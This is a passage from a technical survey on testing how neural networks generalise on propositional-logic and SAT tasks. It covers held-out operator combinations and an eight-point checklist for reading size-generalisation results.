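The check also works only for satisfiable problems. For an unsatisfiable 2-SAT problem, a model could instead write out the contradictory chain of rules, but a proof that a 3-SAT problem is unsatisfiable can be too long to write.

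A program could extract a valid assignment from a classifier that answers only "sat" or "unsat". It would take a problem that the classifier labels "sat", add a sentence fixing the first variable as true, and query the classifier again. If the label changed to "unsat", the program would fix that variable as false instead. It would then repeat this for each remaining variable, keeping the earlier values fixed. If the classifier were always right, this would produce a valid assignment after one added query per variable. The added sentences would make later queries unlike the training problems, which would cause some of the failures.

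### Operators never seen together

Another design leaves a combination of logical operators out of the training data. In *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025) applied it to a task from Hahn, Kreber and colleagues, in which the model writes a satisfying assignment for a propositional formula. They first found that the right-hand branch of a formula in the original data was usually much larger than the left-hand one, and that models trained on this data lost at least 25% of their accuracy on mirrored formulas. After balancing the branches, they repeated the earlier length test on formulas of up to 50 symbols. The tree encoding still scored higher than the standard one (77.4% against 66.2%), but both scored lower than in the original study.

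They then made seven training sets, each without one pattern, such as "not" applied to an "or". Where possible, they rewrote formulas containing the pattern instead of deleting them. For example, "not (a or b)" became "(not a) and (not b)", which has the same solutions. A rewritten training set therefore has the same size and correct answers as the original, so harder answers cannot explain a failure on the missing pattern.

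The transformers generalised well to four of the seven patterns left out of training. For instance, a model trained without "not b" could still handle it, because its training data included "not" with the other four variables. But models failed when the training data never applied "not" to a particular operator. Without "not (… or …)" in training, none of the architectures could solve even "not (a or b)". Models trained on the full data scored at least 97.5% on a test set of such short formulas. The standard transformer often gave an answer that fitted the formula without the "not", so it seems to have learned negation separately for each operator.

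A model's accuracy on one held-out pattern may not be typical of its accuracy on others. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) held out pairs of operations. Accuracy was between 88 and 94% on the pairs used in training, but ranged from 28.2 to 73.2% on four of the held-out pairs. The lowest score was for a pair whose first operation discards information.

The design also suits small models better than pretrained ones. An experimenter can remove "not (… or …)" from the fine-tuning data but not from the web text T5 was pretrained on, so success on that pattern might come from pretraining.

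### A checklist for size tests

Each of these checks prevents a specific mistake in reading a size test.

1. **Test a different sampler at the training sizes.** Otherwise a model that relied on its sampler's statistics all along, like BERT on Rule-Priority and Label-Priority problems, may seem to have a problem with size. Vompa and Tammet note that these statistics include features of a problem's structure as well as simple counts. A second sampler only exposes the cues that differ between the two.

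2. **Compute the chance level at each size.** This prevents a change in the mix of labels from passing for a change in ability. The mix can be extreme. For one test, Zhang and colleagues used only unsatisfiable formulas, 70 at each of 13 sizes from 5 to 140 variables, so a program that always answered "unsatisfiable" would have scored 100%. The baseline should include the best constant answer, which on one PITA split scored 85.7% when the reported chance level was 15%.

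3. **Balance the labels and report each one separately.** In *SATBench* (2025), models were right on 67.3% of the hard satisfiable problems and 39.3% of the hard unsatisfiable ones. A score on the satisfiable problems alone would look like modest skill. Together, the two figures average 53.3%, so the models could hardly tell the two kinds apart. Balanced labels do not remove cues that predict the label.

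4. **Train with several random starts.** A single run can be lucky or unlucky, as with the two sorting solutions. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same language task. Accuracy on the standard test was always between 83.6% and 84.8%, but on one kind of unfamiliar sentence it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, saw similarly large differences on longer additions. Repeating only the fine-tuning may still miss most of the variation. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), with 43 pretraining runs and 10 fine-tuning runs from each, the choice of pretraining run explained 73.6% of the variance.

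5. **Choose the model without looking at the long test set.** Picking the training step that does best on long problems overstates the result, since performance on long inputs can peak early and then fall, as Vasylenko and colleagues found. Picking by accuracy on short problems has a different fault. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), generalisation kept improving after accuracy on familiar data had levelled off, so stopping early greatly underestimated it. *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021) recommends a separate validation set for generalisation. For a model trained on 5 to 12 variables, that could be problems with 16 variables, with 20 and above kept for the final test.

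6. **Measure difficulty with a solver.** This guards against calling a test hard because it is large. Clause counts are not enough. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) built two families of unsatisfiable formulas with nearly the same ratio of clauses to variables. At about 60 variables, the median number of conflicts was 117 in one and 5,550 in the other. Conflict counts depend on the solver, however, and as the paper's title warns, a problem that is hard for a solver may not be hard for a model.

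7. **Test rare inputs at the training length.** Random test problems can hide a faulty method because they seldom contain the cases where it fails. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) points out that in random binary addition, the chance of a carry running through k places is 2⁻ᵏ, so a test on random sums will not notice a model that fails after 20 places. Zhou and colleagues, in their work on RASP-L, therefore tested sums with the longest possible carries separately. Lee and colleagues built a test set with at least 500 sums for each carry length, and found that a model writing answers from the first digit dropped to 80% when the carry ran through all 20 digits. For satisfiability, the rare cases might be contradictions that involve unusually many clauses. Passing such a test only covers the rare cases that the experimenter thought of.

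8. **Test a second unseen size range, and report each size.** This prevents a model that has only stretched a little past its training range from passing for one that has learned the procedure. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trains on lengths below 20 and tests at 20, 25 and so on up to 60. An average over those nine lengths would be 44% both for a model that is perfect up to 35 and always wrong from 40, and for one that is right 44% of the time at every length.
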